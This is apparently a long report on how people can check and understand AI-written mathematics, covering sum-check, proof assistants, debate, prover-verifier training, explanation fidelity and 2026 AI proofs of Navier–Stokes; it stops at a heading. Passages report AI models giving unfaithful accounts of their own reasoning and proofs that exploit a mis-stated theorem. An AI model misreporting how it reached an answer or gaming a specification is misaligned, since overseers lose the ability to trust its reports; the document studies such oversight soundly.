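A checker can do more if allowed to ask questions. Suppose a woman tells a colour-blind man that one ball is red and another is green, but they look the same to him. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. If he repeats the test 20 times and she is right every time, he can be almost certain that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know what red looks like.

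This is a simple *interactive proof*, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) defines an interactive proof as an exchange of messages between a prover with unlimited computing power and a checker who has limited time and can make random choices. The checker then accepts or rejects the claim. An honest prover should be able to convince her of a true claim, but no prover should have more than a small chance of convincing her of a false one.

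### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which *State of the Art Report* (2023) credits to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, lets a checker confirm an enormous sum without adding it up. Take the polynomial

g(x, y, z) = xy + 2yz + 3xz.

The prover claims that the expression's values add up to 12 over all eight ways of setting x, y and z to 0 or 1. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime, here 101, so the checker has 101 numbers to choose from when she picks one at random.

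In the first round, the prover leaves x as a letter and adds up the four values of g in which y and z are 0 or 1. The result is 8x + 2. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 2 and 10, and confirms that they add up to 12. She then picks a random value for x, say 7. Since 8 × 7 + 2 = 58, the prover must now show that the four values of g with x = 7 add up to 58. The next two rounds do the same for y and z:

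| Round | Prover sends | Checker's test | Her random choice | Claim still to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8x + 2 | 2 + 10 = 12 | x = 7 | 58 |
| 2 | 16y + 21 | 21 + 37 = 58 | y = 4 | 85 |
| 3 | 29z + 28 | 28 + 57 = 85 | z = 2 | 86 |

No letters are left, so the checker works out g(7, 4, 2) = 28 + 16 + 42 = 86 herself. It matches, and she accepts.

Suppose the prover falsely claims a total of 13. The true expression, 8x + 2, would fail the first test, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 9x + 2, which gives 2 + 11 = 13. Two different expressions of this kind have straight-line graphs that meet at most once, here at x = 0. If the checker picks 7, the false expression gives 65 and the true one gives 58, so the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. The prover can escape detection only if, in one of the three rounds, the checker happens to pick a point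 where the true and false lines meet, and the chance of that is at most 3 in 101. Otherwise the last claim is false too, and the checker's own calculation exposes it.

*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a general limit on the chance of error. The limit is the number of variables times the degree of the polynomial, divided by the number of values the checker can choose from. With 100 variables, degree 3 and a prime above 10¹⁸, this limit is less than 3 in 10¹⁶.

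The protocol saves no work in the small example, which has only eight values to add. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ values, but the checker needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of her own.

Sums like this can settle questions that have nothing to do with addition. In the Pythagorean triples problem, write 1 for red and 0 for blue. For a triple with colours a, b and c, the expression

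(1 − abc)(1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c))

is 0 if all three colours are the same and 1 otherwise. Multiplying these expressions for all the triples gives 1 for a colouring that works and 0 for any other, so the sum over all colourings counts the ones that work. In theory, a prover could therefore convince a person that no colouring works up to 7,825 by using sum-check to show that the count is 0. The prime would have to be larger than the number of colourings, so that only a count of 0 could leave a remainder of 0. But the prover would have to work out sums over 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

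### What Shamir's theorem allows

Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs apply to a much wider range of questions than this. In a theorem known as IP = PSPACE, he showed that the questions with interactive proofs are exactly those a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes.

*A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) describes Shamir's protocol as a recursive use of sum-check on one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. The problem is to decide whether the first player can always win a certain game. Two players take turns choosing "true" or "false" for the variables in a logical formula, and the first player wins if the formula comes out true. A complete strategy may be far too long to write down, since it needs a reply to every possible sequence of moves. After a conversation of manageable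 length, a checker could still become almost certain that a winning strategy exists without having any idea how to win the game.

In theory, then, people could check a superhuman reasoner's answers without trusting it, even on questions they could never work through themselves. But the theorem assumes that the question has an exact mathematical form and that the prover can do whatever computation the answer requires.

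### What proof assistants leave to people

Mathematicians use a simpler arrangement for AI-written proofs. The AI system produces a complete formal proof and a proof assistant's kernel checks it, so the result does not depend on chance. The check is only as reliable as the kernel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a *soundness bug* can let a kernel accept a proof of a false statement, from which every other statement follows. Carneiro (2026) reports in *Lean4Lean* that an effort to prove parts of a kernel correct exposed one such bug in Lean, which has since been fixed.

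Lean's developers publish test results for more than a dozen independent kernels. If one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug.

A proof can also mislead without any bug in the kernel, for instance by changing what the symbols in the theorem mean. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest mistakes from proofs designed to deceive, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem in a separate file, and comparator builds the AI system's proof in an isolated part of the computer. It then checks that the proof establishes exactly her statement, using only the axioms she allows. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, she can add a second kernel, and then only one of the two has to be correct.

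The person still has to make sure that the statement means what she intended. Suppose she wants a proof of the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. She writes, "For every number N, there are primes p and q above N that differ by at most 2," but forgets to require that p and q be different. With that requirement, "at most 2" would be fine, since two different primes above 2 can't differ by 1. Without it, an AI system can use the same prime for both, and the statement follows from the fact, known since Euclid, that there are infinitely many primes. Every kernel would correctly accept the proof, even though it doesn't prove the twin prime conjecture.

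A mistake in a definition has the same effect. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) gives the example of a theorem about multiplication that relies on a faulty definition of multiplication.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which people check only whether the kernel accepted a mathematical proof and whether the statement is the intended one. They never review the proof itself.

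### Two AI systems and a human judge

Nobody can write "Is this medical advice sound?" as a theorem in Lean. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed extending the idea of interactive proofs to such questions. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides who is right. In sum-check, a prover who starts with a false claim has to keep defending false claims until one is simple enough to check. In a debate, the opponent picks the claim for the judge to examine. Irving and his co-authors showed that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE, assuming she judges the last small step correctly.

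*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate with 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical. After a debate, the share of correct judgments rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. After a conversation with a single AI adviser, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the adviser argued against people who were right at first, only about half kept the right answer.

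In a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to judge claims about little-known technologies. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so judges who merely stopped trusting their mistaken first impressions and guessed would have accounted for about half of the gain from debate.

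The debaters in the COVID-19 study also had scientific sources to cite, so they may have helped mainly by supplying facts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that many earlier experiments hid a text from the judge and let the debaters quote it, and that tests on mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains from debate. As in those tests, a judge of superhuman reasoning would have the relevant facts but be unable to follow what the debaters did with them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a suggestion by Irving and Amanda Askell that debate helps only judges above a minimum level of ability. If so, that level may rise as the questions get harder.

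Judges are also influenced by how each side presents its case and which side speaks first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong. People were right 63% of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. A proof-checking kernel isn't subject to these biases, but it can only check formal proofs.

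### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can also try to make an AI system's answers easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with school arithmetic problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a language model only to get the right answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on the model's earlier ones.

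The researchers then trained the large model together with a much smaller one, the verifier. They rewarded the large model in one role for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in another for wrong solutions that it rated highly. They then trained the verifier on the wrong solutions it had rated highly and repeated the process. Over several rounds, the correct solutions became easier for people to judge as well, while the mistakes in the deliberately wrong ones became subtler.

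This training improved accuracy about half as much as training for correctness alone, and people could judge the solutions about as well as before either kind of training. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the model trained this way and 80% for the one trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues called the lost accuracy a "legibility tax".

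The loss of accuracy from making solutions easier to check may be avoidable. Kim and Lee had one model solve the problems and trained another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The original solutions were correct for 57.0% of the problems, and the rewritten ones for 56.9%. Kim and Lee used small models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Both studies also relied on simple problems with known answers, which the training required, so they provide little evidence about proofs that would take experts months to read.

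### What a convinced checker may still lack

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible solution from an explanation of how the model reached it. They argue that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high, and a reader can confirm that a solution is correct without knowing where it came from. Putting correctness first is reasonable for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, but it is less helpful to a mathematician who wants to use the method on another problem.

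Carro and colleagues came close to testing this. Some of their judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, which was too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Even a score clearly above 50% would have been weak evidence of understanding, because all the claims on a topic followed from the same general view, and a judge could have answered correctly just by adopting that view.

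Some interactive proofs are designed so that the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff called them *zero-knowledge* proofs. The colour-blind man always knew whether he had swapped the balls, so he could have written a convincing record of 20 rounds without the woman's help. The real record convinced him only because he knew that she had answered without seeing the coin.

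The checker learns a little more from ordinary sum-check, but not enough to explain the result. Suppose a prover had convinced her that no colouring works up to 7,825, and she then wondered whether one would work if a single triple could be all red. She would have to change the polynomial and question the prover again from the first round.

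## Simplified explanations and the feeling of understanding

A checker who wants to know why a result holds can ask an AI system for an explanation short enough to follow. She can always get one, because anything can be described briefly if the description doesn't have to be accurate.

### Fidelity and simplicity

Suppose a bank's program approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income, has never missed a payment and meets six other conditions, such as having lived at the same address for a year. The *simplicity* of an explanation is how little a person has to take in, which here means how few conditions it has. Its *fidelity* is how often following it leads to the same decision as the program's.

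Of 1,000 applicants, 700 have a steady income, 500 of these have also never missed a payment, and 440 meet all eight conditions. Three of the other six conditions account for 45 of the 60 refusals among applicants who meet the first two.

| Explanation: the program approves… | Conditions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 56% |
| anyone with a steady income | 1 | 74% |
| anyone with a steady income and no missed payments | 2 | 94% |
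| anyone who also meets the three conditions that matter most | 5 | 98.5% |
| anyone who meets all eight | 8 | 100% |

All 60 of the two-condition explanation's mistakes are about people who met both conditions and were still refused. These people are the most likely to want an explanation, and this one implies that they got the loan. Its fidelity also depends on who applies. In a university town where 300 of the 500 people who meet both conditions fail one of the program's other conditions, fidelity drops to 70%, even though the program and the explanation are the same.

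*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a useful distinction between soundness (nothing but the truth) and completeness (the whole truth). Suppose most, but not all, people who meet two conditions get a loan. The explanation "Most people who meet these two conditions get a loan" is sound but incomplete, and changing "most people" to "everyone" would make it unsound as well.

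Fidelity is harder to measure when the explanation describes what happens inside an AI model. Pierucci and colleagues describe a method that turns a model's internal activity into words and then tries to reconstruct the activity from those words alone. A closer reconstruction indicates that the words contain more of the original information. But a machine might pick up information from details of wording that mean nothing to a human reader, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that people can learn as much from the description.

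### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often fail to notice the gaps in their own explanations. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. After seeing examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work and rated their understanding again.

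People rated their understanding of how devices work lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three studies with 607 people.

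The fall may partly reflect a change in what people thought they were rating. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suggest that people first judge how well they know what a device does, and think about its mechanism only after trying to explain it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while connecting a phone to a speaker, and who wants instructions rather than an account of radio waves. On this account, people first answer an easier question honestly, but their rating is still a poor guide to whether they can explain the mechanism. A mathematician who is used to applying a theorem could likewise mistake that familiarity for an understanding of its proof.

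The illusion was also strongest for devices with visible parts. A person looking at a can opener can work out some of how it works and may think she already knew it. A clear explanation could have a similar effect, because the reader can see every step while she reads.

### How much of an explanation people can use

Lage and her co-authors measured what makes an explanation hard to use. They wrote rules about the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens, such as "if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, serve dairy or vegetables", so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to say whether it would still be right if one fact changed. About 370 of the 900 people recruited passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis.

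Each new concept added about 6 seconds to the time people needed, and each extra line added about 1 second. People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules named a combination of conditions and then used the name than when the rules spelled out the combination each time. The participants had only just met the names, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the research on chunking. Learning a new concept takes time, and readers who use it only once or twice may not save enough time later to make up for it.

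Longer explanations and new concepts had no significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. But people made more mistakes on questions where they had to say what would change than on those where they had to predict a recommendation.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice its mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some people saw these amounts and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, and both versions made the same predictions for nearly every apartment.

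People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they were no better at deciding when to follow it. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

The researchers suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In another experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than before. In the last experiment, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the gap between the groups almost disappeared. So people probably missed the mistake because their attention was elsewhere, even though they had all the information they needed to find it. Many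 could predict the model's output without asking where its method would fail.

Studies of explanations written by language models have produced mixed results. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding a written explanation to charts of how a model had reached its output raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. Their trust rose too, apparently because they felt they understood more. Rozenblit and Keil's results are a reason not to rely on such ratings. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations, but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly.

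By contrast, *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that a language model's explanations raised 20 volunteers' accuracy on a set of 12 questions by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The added confidence was warranted, since accuracy rose too. But if the explanations were mostly right, the volunteers could have gained this much accuracy by trusting them, without understanding the reasoning.

### When a false explanation is good enough

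An explanation with low fidelity can still provide understanding. Elgin and de Regt both accept that people can understand the world through theories that are not strictly true. Newton's theory of gravity is a good example, because it treats gravity as a force acting across empty space, whereas Einstein's theory treats it as a curvature of space and time.

A student who knows Newton's theory can still explain why distant planets have longer years. The Sun's pull keeps a planet in its orbit, so for a circular orbit of radius r,

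GM/r² = v²/r,

where M is the Sun's mass, G is a constant and v is the planet's speed. The speed is therefore √(GM/r), and the length of the year, 2πr/v, grows in proportion to r^(3/2). If the Earth were twice as far from the Sun, its year would be about 2.8 times as long. The student can use the same reasoning for satellites. By this report's working definition, she understands the result. Physicists also know where Newton's theory goes wrong. Mercury's orbit, for instance, turns by about a hundredth of a degree more per century than the theory predicts.

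Newton also provided an example of the opposite, a correct answer with a bad explanation. In the 1690s Samuel Pepys asked him which was most likely: at least one six with 6 dice, at least two with 12, or at least three with 18. Newton correctly calculated that it was the first. But according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026), his verbal explanation would have led to wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem. With fair dice, the chances are about 67%, 62% and 60%. If the dice are loaded so that each shows a six a quarter of the time, the order reverses, with chances of about 82%, 84% and 86%.

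Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry that AI will make such mistakes more common in science, leaving researchers to "produce more but understand less". They expect scientists who trust AI tools to overestimate how deeply they understand their subject. Scientists may also think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tools, or wrongly believe the tools are free of any point of view.

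Their paper makes an argument and doesn't measure how often this happens. It does point to a social cause of overconfidence. People rely on what others in their community know, and can easily come to trust an AI system in the same way. Shiffrin and his co-authors describe a related illusion, in which people admit that they don't fully understand something but assume that the best experts do. There may be no expert who fully understands a new AI-written proof.

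In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) responds to the broader charge that scientists suffer from illusions of understanding. He argues that every scientific explanation is incomplete, and that scientists who treat theirs as provisional aren't deceived. He recommends that they commit to predictions before seeing the data, so that a bad explanation can fail. The main danger of a simplified explanation is therefore that its user doesn't know where it stops working. Unlike a physicist using Newton's theory, an applicant who reads the bank's two conditions doesn't know those limits.

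### The reasoning that models write down

Many language models write a long piece of reasoning before they answer. This text seems to offer a ready-made explanation, but it may be hard to read and may not be *faithful*, meaning it may not reflect what produced the answer.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how useful a larger model's reasoning is to a weaker reader. They gave two small language models progressively longer opening portions of this reasoning and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. They used 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models.

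The more accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to its readers, which were small AI models, though the correlation was weak (−0.39). The most accurate model came eleventh out of 12 for usefulness, but one of the next most accurate came first. Short reasoning wasn't especially useful. One model averaged 686 tokens and came seventh, while another averaged 5,716 and came second. Because the readers were AI models, the results are only indirect evidence about people.

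An explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the model reached its answer, even if it correctly shows why the answer is right. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a version of Claude added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the size of the sum, and another worked out that the last digit was 5. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which it had not used.

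A mathematician who wants to understand a theorem may therefore not need faithful reasoning, because a proof can explain the theorem however the model found it, but someone who wants to know whether to trust the model's next answer does. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning was faithful by adding hints about the answers to questions. When the hints changed a model's answer, they appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time, and in that of DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, replied that these hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. When they used hints that took several steps of work, the reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used them. Written reasoning may thus be most informative about hard problems, though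 newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied what written reasoning does for human readers. They showed school leavers R1's answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw something different alongside the answers:

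| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the full reasoning was "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures are less clear. The full reasoning made people much more willing to accept right answers but hardly more willing to accept wrong ones, and they judged as many answers correctly with it as with arguments on both sides. Each person judged only eight answers, so a six-point difference in correct judgments could easily be due to chance. No group in their table did much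 better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Readers are poor judges of which reasoning helps them. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted mistakes in a model's reasoning and found that people's trust depended more on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion than on whether the reasoning was sound. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) had 50 people compare different ways of presenting the reasoning. They preferred one format but were better at finding mistakes in another, a simpler step-by-step text.

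### Testing for real understanding

A better test is to ask someone to predict new cases, but the choice of cases matters. A person who believes the two-condition explanation of the bank's program will predict 94% of decisions correctly if the examiner picks applicants at random, but none if he picks only from the 60 whom the explanation gets wrong. A good test therefore includes cases in which a tempting simplification would fail, like the apartment with three bathrooms.

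An examiner can also plant errors in an argument and ask the reader to find them. Some passages should have no errors, or a reader who rejected everything would get full marks. The reader should also have to say what is wrong, and some errors should be missing steps, which readers in *Critical or Compliant?* often overlooked. In the study behind *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that turns a model's reasoning into interactive diagrams, participants summarised the model's strategy, identified particular steps and flaws, and judged the final answer.

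Transfer is a more demanding test, in which the examiner takes the explanation away and sets a different problem that the same idea can solve. The test needs a comparison group that reads an unrelated explanation. The AlphaZero experiment with grandmasters had no such group. Waiting a few days before the test also helps, so that the reader can't rely on wording she has just seen.

Someone has to mark all these tests, which is difficult if nobody yet understands the proof. A proof assistant can do part of the marking. The examiner changes one of the theorem's assumptions, the reader predicts which step will fail, and the software checks the prediction. In the proof that √2 is irrational, for example, replacing 2 with 4 or 6 makes the software stop at the step that needs a prime. But √6 is irrational, while √4 is not. A reader who understands the proof will predict that it fails for both numbers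 but can be repaired for 6 by using the prime 2 or 3 instead. The software can then check her repair.

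## AI-written proofs of 2026 as a test of human understanding

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. The newsletter Understanding AI calls it the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. By the end of November, AI systems had also produced proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann Hypothesis, two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof as a paper with Lean code, but Alpöge released only code for the Riemann Hypothesis, so readers of that proof had no paper to start from.

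### Proof digestion

Terence Tao uses the term *proof digestion* for the work of reorganising, simplifying and connecting a proof after people know it is correct. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) summarises a July talk in which he described the stages a result goes through. Someone finds and verifies a proof, someone explains it, other mathematicians accept it and use it, and eventually it gets into textbooks. Tao thinks AI is already good at finding and verifying proofs, and that the difficulty begins with explaining them. Engineers and physicists get their mathematics from textbooks, so a result that stops at verification is of little use to them.

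In his essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he says AI tools have a mixed record at explaining proofs. He expects them to improve, but notes that a good explanation is a "fuzzier" target than a correct proof. A developer can reward a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, but no program can check as reliably whether a person will understand it.

Tao has digested several proofs himself. Sendov's conjecture says that if all the zeros of a polynomial lie in a disc of radius 1, then each zero has a critical point (a point where the derivative is zero) within a distance of 1. For example, z² − 1 has zeros at 1 and −1, and its only critical point is 0, exactly 1 away from both. Reservoir's *Sendov's conjecture in Lean*, which formalises Tao's digestion of a proof, also covers the case where the distance has to be as large as 1, which happens only for polynomials like z² − 1 or z³ − 1, whose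 zeros are evenly spaced around the edge of the disc. A reader who knows this can say what would change if one of the zeros moved.

Mathematicians can digest an AI-written proof quickly. The feed archive TagTeam lists Tao's "A digestion of unit distance constructions" on 3 July, about six weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity u and pressure p change over time:

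∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f and ∇·u = 0.

Here (u·∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own momentum along, Δu is friction within the fluid, and f is any outside force. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite after a finite time.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down if a smooth force drives the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced a 166-page paper and 616,000 lines of Lean. The official prize problem includes this version with a force, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people mean the version without one when they refer to the problem, and that OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. Gamburd knew of nobody who had publicly claimed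 to have read the whole paper. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) reports that four days after the announcement there was no refereed independent verification.

The agents had to find a flow whose velocity becomes infinite while the force required by the equations stays smooth. Writing down a velocity that becomes infinite and calculating the required force is easy, but that force usually becomes infinite too.

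Two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai soon began to explain how the agents' flow works. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, first posted in September, rewrote the first half of the argument for human readers. They covered the rest in November (Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*). In outline, the proof goes like this:

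1. Start with a swirling flow that shrinks towards a point. Its top speed grows about tenfold each time the time left falls to a hundredth of what it was.
2. This flow nearly satisfies the equations. Most of the error lies in a ring around the axis of the swirl, and cancelling it directly would take an infinite force.
3. Add rapid ripples inside the ring. Their velocity averages out to zero, but they still move momentum. If a ripple's outward speed is 2 cos s and its speed around the axis is 3 cos s, both average zero, but their product, 6 cos² s, averages 3.
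4. Choose the ripples so that the momentum they move cancels the error in the ring.
5. The ripples create new errors. Further ripples and other corrections reduce these, and repeating the process leaves an error so small near the blow-up that a smooth force can account for it.

The third step also explains why the swirling flow in the first step needs so much care. Doubling the size of a ripple quadruples the momentum it moves, and reversing the ripple leaves that momentum unchanged, because both speeds change sign. Ripples can therefore add to the flow of momentum in certain directions but can't subtract from it. The proof uses two families of ripples, each with its own direction, so it works only if the error is a combination of these directions with positive amounts of each. Most of Part I builds a swirling flow for which this is true.

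Later errors can point in any direction, but by then the main ripples are in place and can be adjusted slightly. If a ripple has size 10 and the adjustment is v, the square of its size changes from 100 to 100 + 20v + v². When v is small, the change is mostly 20v, which can be positive or negative.

A reader who has followed this much can explain why the fluid can blow up while the force stays smooth, and where the proof would fail if the first error pointed the wrong way. She couldn't check the hundreds of estimates that turn the outline into a proof, but a person can form every concept the outline requires.

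Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics, but they reworked parts of the argument. They introduced a simpler model to explain the centre of the swirling flow, and they calculate the pressure once in each round of corrections, whereas OpenAI's paper does so several times. Their two papers run to more than 280 pages. A proof can evidently get longer as it becomes easier to follow, so the length of a text is an unreliable measure of understanding.

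### Doing something new with the proof

A readable account of a proof is imperfect evidence that people understand it, since AI systems can help write the account, as they did with Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof. People show their understanding better when they can answer a new question about the proof.

In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), also from September, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol proved that a class of flows sharing some features with the one in OpenAI's proof can't blow up if the force is *analytic*. An analytic function's values near one point determine it everywhere. The force in OpenAI's proof is smooth but not analytic, because it is zero outside a limited region without being zero everywhere. A force of zero is also analytic, so a blow-up without a force would need a flow outside the class they studied.

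This question tests understanding because answering it requires working out what follows when one part is changed. However, the three could answer it from what OpenAI's paper states about the finished flow, without following every step of its construction. Their result shows that within weeks experts understood what kind of object the agents had found, but not that they understood the whole proof.

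Experts had a head start in understanding the proof because they already knew many of its ingredients. Using ripples to supply a missing average flow of momentum is central to *convex integration*, a technique that Camillo De Lellis and László Székelyhidi developed for fluid equations years earlier, so a specialist could recognise that part of the proof as one familiar chunk. Gamburd regards the whole proof as derived from the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been building blow-ups for simpler equations with pencil and paper. People in the field would understand both their method and OpenAI's, but Lei and Ren describe a difference between the two. The earlier constructions stack finer and finer layers of ripples, each amplified by the flow already there, whereas OpenAI's ripples repair a single collapsing flow.

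### A proof that came with people who could explain it

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had spent about a year extending the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. In August they obtained blow-ups for two related systems of equations, and Buckmaster explained the main ideas of these proofs to Tao in a half-hour phone call. The call was short partly because Tao had himself constructed a blow-up for a modified version of the Navier–Stokes equations, so Buckmaster could leave out most of the background.

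In the pair's work with Coiculescu on a simpler equation, for fluid moving through a porous material, Claude first produced an "overly complicated" version of the result, according to *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026). The human authors simplified it with ideas of their own, some of them inspired by convex integration, and then used Claude and Codex to formalise the argument in Lean. They digested the proof before publishing it, whereas OpenAI published first and left most of that work to others.

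### The paper and the code

Lean checked OpenAI's code, but a reader who wants to understand the proof will study the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen warned in October 2026, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, that the code and the paper can contain different arguments.

They illustrate the problem with p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that claimed p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but p(0) is 1. When they asked for the same proof in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong.

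Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean version needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues say they are not claiming the paper is wrong.

The extra derivative is probably harmless, since the functions are infinitely differentiable. But the mismatches show that Lean's check establishes the theorem, not the paper's explanation of why it is true. Being confident in that explanation requires people to work through it, as Lei and Ren did.

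Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding which programs halt. That result concerns every possible text, so it doesn't rule out people comparing this particular paper with its code.

### Seventeen million lines and no paper

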